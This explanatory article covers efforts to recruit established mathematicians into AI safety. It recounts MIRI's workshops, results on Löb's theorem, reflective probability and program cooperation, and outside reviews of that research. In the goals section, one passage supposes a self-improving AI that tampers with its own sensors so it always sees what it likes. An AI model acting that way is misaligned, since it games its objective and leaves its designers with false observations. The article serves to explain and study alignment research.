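# Recruiting established mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists into AI safety

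## Why do AI safety groups want senior mathematicians, and what do they ask of them?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the technical work is on alignment, which means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend rather than a similar goal that happened to score well in training. Most people in the field train models and run experiments on them. Since 2012, a few institutes and charities, and later some public funders, have also tried to recruit pure mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, especially established ones, meaning those who had a tenured post or a comparable record before working on AI safety.

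Pure mathematicians study numbers, shapes and other abstract structures, usually without an application in mind. They try small cases, guess a general statement, look for a definition that makes it provable, and write a proof that other specialists can check. Theoretical computer scientists work in much the same way on questions about computation, such as how many steps any algorithm needs for a task, or what a dishonest participant can achieve in a cryptographic protocol.

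### Well-posed and unclear problems

A problem is well-posed when its terms are defined and specialists would agree on what counts as a solution. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is one of the clearest examples. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a point on a plane) and returns another. The hypothesis is that every zero of the function, apart from a known family at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lies on the vertical line where the first coordinate is a half. By 2021, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked trillions of zeros by computer, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but this didn't prove the hypothesis because infinitely many zeros remained. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it on 20 November 2026, working with the company's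 model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it within a day.

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement typed at the top of the file. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* points out, somebody still has to check that this is the statement people cared about. That check is a small job for a conjecture whose statement specialists have agreed on for 167 years.

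One instruction from AI safety is to make sure a system's goals stay the same as it improves itself. Nobody can yet state this formally, because there is no settled definition of a goal. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an invitation to working mathematicians, sets out two candidate definitions, and both are worth testing on this instruction.

Economists describe an agent by a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent chooses whatever makes the expected value of *u* highest. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey four axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some such function, and that the function is unique up to replacing *u* by *au* + *b*, with *a* positive. So "the same goals" could mean that the improved system's function is *au* + *b*, where *u* is the old function and *a* is positive.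 This definition is precise, but it assumes a fixed list of outcomes, and a system that has improved itself may describe the world in new terms, with a new list. The definition doesn't specify which function on the new list would represent the same goals.

Theoretical neuroscience defines a goal differently, as a probability distribution *g* over the observations an agent would like to receive. Levine converts *g* into a utility *u* by summing log *g* over the observations, but this can only produce utilities that depend on observations alone. Suppose the improved system learns to tamper with its own sensors so that it always sees what it likes. It has kept its goal as defined by *g* and become very good at reaching it, but if the goal is defined by a utility function over the actual state of the world, the system has replaced it.

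Watching the system's behaviour does not settle the matter either. In a result that Levine explains, Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent copes well with enough changes to its surroundings, an observer can infer its world model, its picture of how those surroundings work, from its behaviour. But the proof assumes the observer already knows the agent's utility function. When the goal and the world model are both unknown, many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour.

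The instruction still means something, and most people would recognise a gross violation of it. But the problem is unclear, and part of the work is finding the right definitions. A mathematician can prove a correct theorem about goals that doesn't address any question AI safety researchers are asking.

### The case for recruiting senior people

The recruiters' argument also begins with definitions. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says of safe superintelligence that "we don't yet know the answers, and that's where mathematicians are extremely comfortable". Every research mathematician is used to not knowing whether a statement is true, but fewer are used to not knowing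 which statement they are looking for, and his remark does not distinguish the two. Levine mentions Timothy Gowers's old division of mathematicians into theory builders and problem solvers, and the argument from definitions is an argument for recruiting the theory builders.

AI safety groups also want senior researchers for their technical depth, an argument that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, was making early. In its *2013 in Review*, MIRI complained that the participants in that year's workshops were bright but almost all under 30, with few publications. It thought more experienced people would know related results and formal tools, how to do research, and how to write it up for peer review. The review contains some evidence for this. Its writer could find earlier related work by other people for every open problem that Eliezer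 Yudkowsky, then MIRI's only full-time researcher, had described, and gives seven examples, the oldest from game theory in 1966. None of this work solved the problems to MIRI's satisfaction, but an experienced specialist would probably have known about it.

The young participants did produce mathematics, including seven technical reports after the December workshop alone. Only three of the year's 35 participants held a university faculty post, so this record doesn't show whether a more senior group would have done better.

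Senior mathematicians can also bring other people into AI safety. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a 2026 protest by mathematicians against a contest for solving research problems by prompting AI models, lists what mathematicians do besides proving theorems: they give talks, explain their methods, and mentor students and postdocs. These activities bring new subjects into a department. Famous mathematicians can reach more people. The day after receiving his medal, Tsimerman told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety. Less famous professors can help too. MIRI pointed out that one can state many of its problems as plain logic or computer science, without mentioning AI, and a supervisor who can vouch for a problem in those terms can give it to a student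 at less risk to the student's career.

### What it costs

MIRI noted that universities load some of their best researchers with teaching, grant applications and committee work. It is hard to get long stretches of their remaining time. Even among MIRI's mostly young participants, only five of the 12 people at its three-week workshop in April 2013 stayed for the whole time.

Senior mathematicians who do move into AI safety bring habits formed in other fields. According to MIRI's review, a researcher who treats a safety problem as material for a mathematics journal can spend all day on something very close to the real question that has no value for it. A mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, has a similar worry, writing in a listing that an applicant with excellent mathematical depth but no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful.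 The Alignment Research Center, a small theory group that also recruits through MATS, asks only for a strong mathematical background and mathematical maturity, perhaps because it offers newcomers a research direction that is already written up, while the other mentor decides the topic with them after they arrive.

AI safety groups also want different work from what mathematics rewards. MAISI intends to publish ideas as lecture notes or blog posts where peer review would be too slow, which makes sense for people who think time is short. Fields medallists and most tenured mathematicians can publish this way without risking their careers, but their students need refereed papers to satisfy hiring committees. This weakens the argument that others will follow a senior recruit into the field.

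Recruiting senior researchers also takes work from the safety groups. Leading researchers told MIRI that its work was not formal enough, or that understanding it would take more effort than they were willing to make. Removing that obstacle is slow. A paper setting out one open problem, on agents that build trustworthy successors, took about two months of researcher time. A group could reasonably decide to spend that time on younger people instead. The Fields Institute's Centre for Mathematical AI, in Toronto, has advertised two-year postdoctoral fellowships in mathematics for AI safety, run jointly with the organisation Principles of Intelligence.

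### From attending to moving

What the groups ask for ranges from a weekend to a career. Five degrees of involvement cover nearly all of it.

*Attending* means going to a workshop or conference for a few days or weeks. For example, MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the mathematical physicist John Baez as a participant in December 2013.

*Advising* means offering judgement on other people's work, for instance by commenting on a draft or suggesting a tool. Steve Strogatz and Scott Aaronson advised on Levine's invitation.

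*Taking a grant* means accepting money and promising results, usually while keeping one's current job. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a page from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each.

MAISI wants up to 30 mathematics faculty members to set aside their ordinary duties and spend a semester in the San Francisco Bay Area, with an initial US$10 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Six-week residencies involve a similar commitment on a smaller scale.

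*Moving into the field* means making AI safety one's main research for at least a year. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer and logician at the University of Melbourne, left academia in early 2025 to direct research at the safety organisation Timaeus, as he writes on the MATS mentor page *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*. Tsimerman announced his change of direction only in July 2026, so it is too early to count him.

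Organisers tend to publish attendance because it is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to other results. MIRI's five workshops in 2013 filled 55 places with 35 people, of whom three were faculty and two were people MIRI expected to hire. First-time participants gave a median rating of 8.5 out of 10, yet MIRI saw less independent work afterwards than it had hoped for. In 2016 it held a 22-day colloquium with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Over 50 people from 25 institutions came, but only 15 attended on an average day. MIRI's lists of names are also not fully reliable, since they include one April 2016 workshop twice and repeat the July names under April 2013.

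Attendance figures can also understate a workshop's effects, since some take years to appear. Andrew Critch attended the July 2013 workshop with a Berkeley PhD and no faculty post. Thirteen years later, he and Tsimerman founded MAISI, according to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*.

### Where the mathematics would go

To explain what mathematicians could help with, Levine divides the making of an AI system into five stages and illustrates them all with a hypothetical tool that proves inequalities. Failures appear once people use the tool, and its builders must return to a different stage for each kind of failure.

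| Stage | The inequality tool | What goes wrong in use | Mathematics needed for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Given hypotheses and an inequality, return a checkable proof or "unknown" | The proof is correct, but for a weaker statement than the user meant | Formal specification |
| Measure | Count the benchmark statements proved within a limit on time and length | The score is high because the benchmark is full of short template problems; the user needs one hard lemma | Scoring rules |
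| Train | Show the system many worked proofs | It breaks on equality cases and zero denominators, which were rare in the examples | Design of the distribution of examples |
| Test | Try inequalities withheld from training | It passes because test and training problems share the same forms and substitutions | Construction of adversarial tests |
| Deploy | Mathematicians ask it for lemmas | The failures above come to light | |

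Machine learning researchers concentrate on training and testing, and engineers on deployment. Defining and measuring depend on mathematicians, philosophers, economists and others. As a warning, Levine describes a recommendation system meant to benefit its users. If its builders don't define "benefit" and instead measure time spent on the platform, material that makes people angry or addicted will score well.

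The inequality tool makes the scheme look a little better than it is. The tool can be defined in one line because logicians settled long ago what a proof is. "Keep the goals the same" has no such definition, and a mathematician who took it on might spend years at the first stage. Meanwhile, researchers measure how agentic AI systems have become without defining a goal or a belief. They use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes about half the time. On a set of software tasks, it had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026.

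Levine himself deliberately chooses dry terms to define. A safe system should be legible (people can understand its internal workings), steerable (simple interventions change its behaviour predictably) and cooperative (its dealings with people and other AI systems go well for humanity). The invitation then sorts the questions by field: logicians and game theorists get cooperation, probabilists get agency, algebraists get the concepts a network has learned, and analysts and geometers get how it generalises from its training data.

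### Workshops, residencies and institutes, 2012 to 2027

- **November 2012:** MIRI, trial research workshop
- **April to December 2013:** MIRI, five research workshops
- **May to June 2016:** MIRI and FHI, Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI
- **July 2018:** MIRI, 2nd Workshop on Approaches in AI Alignment
- **3 November to 12 December 2025:** Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*
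- **5 January to 13 February 2026:** PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, London
- **September 2026:** Mathematical AI Safety Institute, launch
- **13 September 2026:** Levine, *Math for AI Safety*
- **January 2027:** Mathematical AI Safety Institute, first research semester

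## What did MIRI's workshops ask mathematicians to do, and what came of them?

MIRI held its first research workshop in Berkeley over eight days in November 2012. The four participants were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano (then a student at UC Berkeley), and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both from Google. They wanted to know how a system that reasons by formal proof could justifiably trust an improved version of itself, and by the end of the workshop they had a new theorem in logic.

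The second workshop, in April 2013, ran for three weeks. MIRI planned for eight newcomers to join the original four for the first nine days, after which the four would carry on alone. Most of the early departures were therefore intended, so they are weak evidence that mathematicians couldn't spare the time. Four more week-long workshops followed in 2013, three in Berkeley and one in Oxford, each with eight to 13 people.

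MIRI asked mathematicians to help define the problems as well as solve them. At the September 2013 workshop on decision theory, participants spent part of the week brainstorming "well-posed problems" in the area. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky telling funders that October, after four workshops, that his next job was to describe a batch of open problems as fast as possible, perhaps on Facebook for the first draft.

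By 2015 the questions were better defined. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who had both come to MIRI through the 2013 workshops, set out a research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Agent foundations is the attempt to define mathematically what a reasoning, goal-directed agent is. In the summer of 2015 MIRI ran six three-day introductory workshops on topics from the agenda. Three covered decision theory, two covered logical uncertainty (what probability to give a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted), and one covered "Vingean reflection" (how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself).

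### Who came, and who came back

MIRI lists participants by name for 19 workshops between November 2012 and December 2016. It lists only institutions for the workshops in the 2016 colloquium series, so the counts below exclude those workshops.

| Period | Workshops | Usual length | Places filled | People new to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 to December 2013 | 6 | A week | 59 | 35 |
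| May 2014 | 1 | Nine days | 9 | 0 |
| May to August 2015 | 6 | Three days | 64 | 35 |
| April to December 2016 | 6 | Three days | 59 | 13 |

That makes 83 people, 33 of whom attended more than once. The same four MIRI staff members attended all six workshops in 2015, taking 24 of the 64 places. MIRI invited only past participants to the May 2014 workshop, but asked anyone with a strong mathematics background to apply for later ones (MIRI, 2014).

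The established researchers are harder to pick out because the list gives affiliations but not ranks. MIRI counted three faculty members among its 2013 participants. John Baez of UC Riverside, the best-known mathematician there, came once, as did Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, and Ilya Shpitser of the University of Southampton. Gregory Wheeler of LMU Munich came twice. None of the four appears on the list after December 2013. Of the 2015 visitors, Holger Dell, a complexity theorist at Saarland University, and Michael Westmoreland of Denison University came to one workshop each.

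Nine younger participants who first came from elsewhere appear later on the list as MIRI staff: Fallenstein, Soares, Andrew Critch, Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. None of them had held a tenured post. The workshops were a rather good way to find young researchers to hire, but they moved no established mathematician into AI safety. Will Sawin and Jeremy Hahn, two of the strongest young visitors, came from Princeton and Harvard in 2013 and went on to careers in pure mathematics.

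### Löb's theorem and the trouble with successors

The first workshops focused on a problem that comes from a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955. A formal theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic can encode statements about its own proofs as statements about numbers, so "T proves P" can be expressed as a sentence in T, written □P.

Löb's theorem is that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. This is odd at first sight. The formula □P → P expresses only that if there is a proof of P, then P is true, and one might expect a sensible theory to prove this about every sentence, including sentences it can't settle. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only about sentences that it proves anyway. The argument is short:

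1. By a standard construction of Gödel's, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P.
2. If T proved L, it would prove □L → P. It would also prove □L, since T can check any particular proof. Together these give P. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so T proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption T proves □P → P. Chaining the two, T proves □L → P.
4. But that is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore □L, and therefore P.

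Suppose an agent takes an action only when it has proved in T that the action meets its goal. It is considering building a successor with the same goal and rule. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, since the point of building it is that it will think of better things to do. It has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only if T proves the action good, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be good.

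The middle step is □P → P, for every P of the form "this action is good". Löb's theorem blocks this step, except for actions that the first agent can already prove good on its own. An agent that strictly follows its rule therefore can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked it out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a draft of about 20,000 words written for mathematicians, which participants in the first two workshops helped refine. "Tiling" means that each agent approves a similar successor with similar goals.

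An easy partial solution is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. The first agent uses a theory T₀, which assumes that whatever T₁ proves is true. Its successor uses T₁, which assumes the same about T₂, and so on. Each agent can then approve the next, but if the chain has 100 theories, the hundredth agent can't approve a successor. A designer could make the chain so long that this wouldn't matter. MIRI's researchers knew this but found it unsatisfying, because the agents would lose mathematical strength while they were supposed to be gaining ability.

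Simply giving an agent full confidence in its successors causes a different failure, the procrastination paradox. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes it for one model based on formal logic. Suppose the agent must press a button on some day, and any day will do. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it now. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed, although every version has proved that it will be.

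Nik Weaver, an analyst at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote one of the most substantial responses from an established mathematician, though he isn't on MIRI's list of participants. "Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness", his reply to the tiling paper, adds to arithmetic a notion of a statement's being assertible, separate from its being provable, and uses it to give agents a basis for acting that they could themselves endorse. He published this answer within months, without changing fields. According to MIRI, he came for the first day of the December 2013 workshop and gave a tutorial on the paper. Fallenstein wrote a commentary on his idea.

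### A probability for truth

The November 2012 theorem came from an attempt to get around the obstacle by using probabilities. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász wrote it up in 2013 as "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic".

Tarski had proved in the 1930s that no consistent theory of this strength can define truth for its own language. Otherwise, it could form a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", and calling that sentence either true or false would lead to a contradiction. One old remedy is to call such sentences undefined. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that this also leaves many sentences of real interest undefined. The four instead replaced true and false with probabilities.

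A function P that assigns a probability to every sentence in a language is coherent if it obeys three rules: tautologies get probability 1; equivalent sentences get equal probabilities; and for any sentences φ and ψ, P(φ) is the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ). Adding a symbol for P to the language lets sentences mention their own probabilities. Ideally, the probabilities P assigns to sentences about P would be accurate, so that whenever P(φ) lies between two rational numbers, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence stating that it does.

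Whether this is possible depends on the endpoints. Take a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1", and suppose first that P must assign probability 1 to every true statement about its exact values. If P(G) < 1, then P assigns probability 1 to that statement, and hence to G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, then P assigns probability 1 to that statement, which implies that G is false, so P(G) = 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

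The paper's reflection principle asks for a little less:

*if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1, for all rational a and b.*

With strict inequalities, G gets probability 1 without contradiction. P also assigns probability 1 to the statements that P(G) is greater than 0.9, greater than 0.99, and so on for every rational number below 1, but it need not assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) equals 1. It can still assign probability 1 to G, which states that P(G) is less than 1, because none of those lower bounds rules out a value slightly below 1. A coherent P can represent its own probabilities to any finite precision but not exactly, and this small imprecision is enough to avoid Tarski's argument.

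The paper uses a fixed-point theorem from topology to prove that such a P exists, but the proof doesn't provide a way to compute it. When Yudkowsky announced the draft in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he wrote that the Löbian obstacle remained, and that removing it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. The workshops produced neither in that form. The result is a real addition to logic and shows a way around a long-standing problem, but it doesn't provide a design for anything.

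At the July 2013 workshop, Sawin found a limit on this approach. Some mathematical claims have the form "every number has property X", where a computer can check any single number. Others have the form "for every number there is a larger one with property X", as in the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes. Ideally, a system would become certain of the true claims of the first kind as evidence builds up. Sawin proved that any coherent assignment of probabilities that does this, and that a computer can approximate, must give probability zero to some true claims of the second kind. The result was precise and surprising, and a logician could appreciate it without any interest in AI.

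### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem is an obstacle in the successor problem, but the proof of the other main result from April 2013 relies on it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In standard game theory, both defect if they play only once. In one variant, the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. Game theorists already knew that a program could cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everyone else. This approach is brittle, because two programs that differ by a single comma will defect against each other.

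LaVictoire had been working on something more robust, and participants in the April workshop improved it into the paper "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma". Its simplest program, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise.

Two differently written FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. By construction, A is equivalent to □B, and B to □A. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable, which makes B true, and B is provable, which makes A true. So the theory proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so "A and B" is provable, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

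FairBot also can't be exploited. It cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, so as long as arithmetic is sound, no program can defect against it while it cooperates. However, it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when defecting would score higher. The paper gives a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

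These programs have unlimited time to search for proofs. In 2016 Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proof searches, which lets programs with limited resources cooperate in the same way. This line of work is the closest to ordinary mathematics of anything from the early workshops, because the game and the programs have exact definitions and anybody who knows some logic can check who wins. The key assumption is that each player can read the other's code and prove things about it. Researchers have since posed further open problems based on the same theorem.

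### December 2013

The workshop of 14 to 20 December 2013 was the largest of the early ones, with 13 listed participants. Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so people wrote up the December results during the week and in the days just after. Fallenstein (2013) introduced the seven short reports in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. Fallenstein wrote three of them, Yudkowsky, Soares, Hahn and Nisan Stiennon wrote one each, and the faculty members wrote none.

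Hahn's report dealt with a problem Christiano had brought, and it is a good example of what participants worked on all week. Suppose you learn that some property Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰. You then pick a number in that range by a formula that has nothing to do with Q, for example by multiplying a huge power tower of sevens by π and keeping the last hundred digits of the whole-number part. The probability that Q holds for your number should be 0.9, but the best proposal then available, by Demski, gave roughly 0.5. It built a random theory one sentence at a time, favouring short sentences and discarding any that contradicted those already in the theory.

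A reader commenting under *Results from MIRI's December workshop* thought Hahn had made a mistake, arguing that the answer comes out right if you start from all possible combinations of truth values and throw out those that break the 90% rule. Hahn conceded that he had written in a rush and that there might be something fishy in the report, then gave a smaller example with three claims, a, b and c, and a fourth, q, which says that exactly one of them is true. Suppose the random process settles a first, then q, then b and c. When q is true, a is true half the time, while b and c are each true a quarter of the time. By symmetry, each should be true a third of the time. The process settles short sentences early, before the constraint can influence them, and this affects the original puzzle because its number has a short description. Another commenter found the example "surprisingly clarifying"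 but still did not think the problem was obviously a concern.

The second theme was the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky wrote up the procrastination paradox, and Fallenstein constructed an infinite descending sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent, so the chain of successors need never end. In the same comment thread, a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's proof relied on an unlisted assumption, and Fallenstein agreed. The reader also argued that such sequences could never be useful, because a computable one can always be collapsed into a single theory. Fallenstein answered that the first theory is already that single theory because it proves everything the later ones do, a step the reader then disputed. Fallenstein still thought the sequence could be useful, because an agent using the first theory can approve a successor that uses the second but not one that uses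 the first.

Baez contributed differently, by discussing and explaining the work in public. Months before he attended a workshop, he started a discussion of the draft on probabilistic truth on Google+, and Yudkowsky linked to it when announcing the paper. After the December workshop he wrote two blog posts about it, and Fallenstein advised readers to read one of them before the reports, as an introduction to the two themes. Explaining the work to other mathematicians was useful, and Baez had an audience that MIRI lacked. But this was advising, and he continued his own research afterwards.

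### An objection from inside

Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who had attended the April workshop, objected in late 2013 that MIRI had oversold the probabilistic reflection result. He thought it was interesting and perhaps relevant to logic or philosophy, but he doubted the standard argument for its relevance to AI, that systems based on logic will have trouble reasoning about their own future behaviour and so need a probabilistic replacement.

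He gave two counterexamples. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without running into Löb's theorem, and he had seen no reason why AI systems should be different. Computer scientists also routinely prove facts about programs. No method can do this for every program, but the programs people actually write are not the hard cases. An AI could likewise restrict itself to successors that are easy to verify. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces, record which pieces can lead to which, and check the resulting diagram completely. He was also unimpressed by the theory of proof-searching agents. MIRI had invented it and nobody else studied it, so he was not surprised that new theorems came easily.

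Fallenstein replied that the second example missed the point. The worry concerned an agent that approves a harmless change to itself because the changed version will still act only on proofs. Such an agent needs to know that its own proofs are sound, which Löb's theorem rules out. The worry had never been that some safe successors might be impossible to verify. Fallenstein then asked Steinhardt to imagine himself as a computer emulation, making billions of small changes to his own mind while trying to keep his values. Ordinary careful reasoning would either let an error through or never give him enough confidence to proceed. Formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew of that could provide that confidence.

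Christiano, who was largely responsible for the result, agreed that Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, had overstated its importance. But he also thought there was something here that nobody understood, since no formal framework captures the ordinary thought that our decisions are good because our beliefs match reality. He called his own contribution plausibly but not obviously significant.

Fallenstein was right on the narrow point about undecidability. Löb's theorem applies to the argument from general trust no matter how well-behaved the programs are. Steinhardt's better point was that an agent needn't rely on that argument, because it can check each successor directly. Whether it could check enough successors much cleverer than itself depends on what such systems would be like. No theorem could settle this in 2013, so MIRI's researchers and their critics could agree that a proof was correct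 and still disagree about whether it mattered.

### Outside reviewers, 2016

That disagreement mattered to a funding decision in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was considering whether to give MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. Open Philanthropy says it found the work unusually hard to judge and set up a review of five results from the previous 18 months. MIRI chose the results, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request.

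Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic. Two of them read each of the four written papers. The funder also commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, had attended two of the 2013 workshops and spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

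The funder asked the external reviewers whether a paper was new, whether its argument was sound, how long someone else would need to get the same result, and how much it added to the understanding of how to reason well when one can't work out all the consequences of what one knows. It asked the advisers how much the work would help with risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the answers for three papers.

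The best-received paper was by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a theorem-proving specialist at Cambridge who had come to the Oxford workshop in 2013. They implemented the descending chain of theories in an existing proof assistant for a system called HOL. Each level of trust requires one extra assumption about the existence of very large sets. Whatever the inner system proves using n of these assumptions is true in the outer system, given n + 1. The external reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but noted that nobody had yet tried it on an actual self-updating program. Soares later reported that a follow-up project under Kumar was going slowly because of practical problems with HOL.

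Reviewers liked the other two much less. "Inductive Coherence", by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims so that the probabilities gradually become consistent with the logical relations between the claims. One professor objected that the algorithm takes doubly exponential time, that a user who stops it early can't tell how close the answer is to its final value, and that the paper didn't explain why this property was the right one to study. The professor called the authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area. The second professor wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier algorithms did not.

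"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One reviewer found gaps in the proof of a main lemma and thought it nearly self-defeating for a theory about limited computing power to assume unlimited computing power. This reviewer estimated that an expert could reproduce the paper's results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in another month or two. The other reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two.

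In a summary that became well known, the funder said the reviewed output was about what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. Its advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Companies now build the leading AI systems with deep learning, which supports the advisers' doubts on that point.

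Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000. It cited several reasons, including its own uncertainty, MIRI's early role in describing the alignment problem, and the hope of having more people with unusual views in a small field. It also noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic about the work.

### What MIRI said back

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and their criticisms mostly reasonable. Soares (2016), by then MIRI's executive director, gave a longer, point-by-point reply in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He had written down his predictions before the reviews came in, so it is possible to check how well MIRI understood its outside readers.

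He predicted the response to "Inductive Coherence" well, giving a 60% chance to an external verdict of "meh". He gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a "good" verdict, but it got the warmest review of the three. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delayed-learning result incorrect. A reviewer found gaps in the proof but suspected they could be filled, and Taylor later published clarifications to fill them.

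Some of the reviewers' objections had mathematical answers. One reviewer asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which weights each forecaster by past success. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, outcomes come in long runs, a single coin flip decides each whole run, and nobody sees the results until the run is over. After a run of ones, a forecaster who always predicts "one" has a better score than a forecaster who correctly says "fifty-fifty". The standard method then gives the lucky forecaster more weight in the next run, even though a new flip of the same fair coin decides it.

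Other objections arose because the reviewers wanted efficient algorithms, while Soares was trying to extend the theory of ideal reasoning to mathematical claims. The existing ideal methods can't run on any computer, so to him, he wrote, "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. He conceded that neither paper was compelling by itself. They were interesting together because one gave a way of respecting logical relations and the other a way of learning statistical patterns, and the obvious methods for the two didn't fit together.

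Yudkowsky, in an email that Soares appended, rejected the idea that difficulty is a sign of value. He wrote that where MIRI's solutions looked hard, MIRI was flailing. The ideas that finally mattered would have cores three paragraphs long, and reviewers would think they could have come up with them. He may be right, and many definitions in mathematics look obvious once somebody has found them. But an outside reader would struggle to judge such an idea when it first appears, because a trivial idea and a deep simple one look alike until people have tried to use them.

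This helps to explain why the HOL paper fared best. People who build proof assistants share a sense of what is hard and what has been tried, and the reviewer could place the paper among half a dozen related projects. The other two papers had no such community, so the reviewers applied the standards of the nearest one. But that doesn't explain the whole verdict. One of the funder's own advisers, judging the work purely as safety research, pointed out that "Inductive Coherence" constrains what a system believes eventually. It allows a system to be certain today of something it hasn't proved, provided it would correct the error with more time, and a system that acts today could do a great deal of harm before then. Soares replied that he was filling basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, which doesn't address the adviser's objection.

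### Logical induction and the end of the workshops

The result that combined the two papers was complete before the reviews came in. MIRI had asked for it to stay confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, who had all taken part in the workshops, released it in September 2016 as "Logical Induction".

The central idea is to treat the probability of a mathematical claim as its price in a market, where a share pays one dollar if the claim turns out to be true. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable way of setting the prices each day so that no such trader exploits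 the market.

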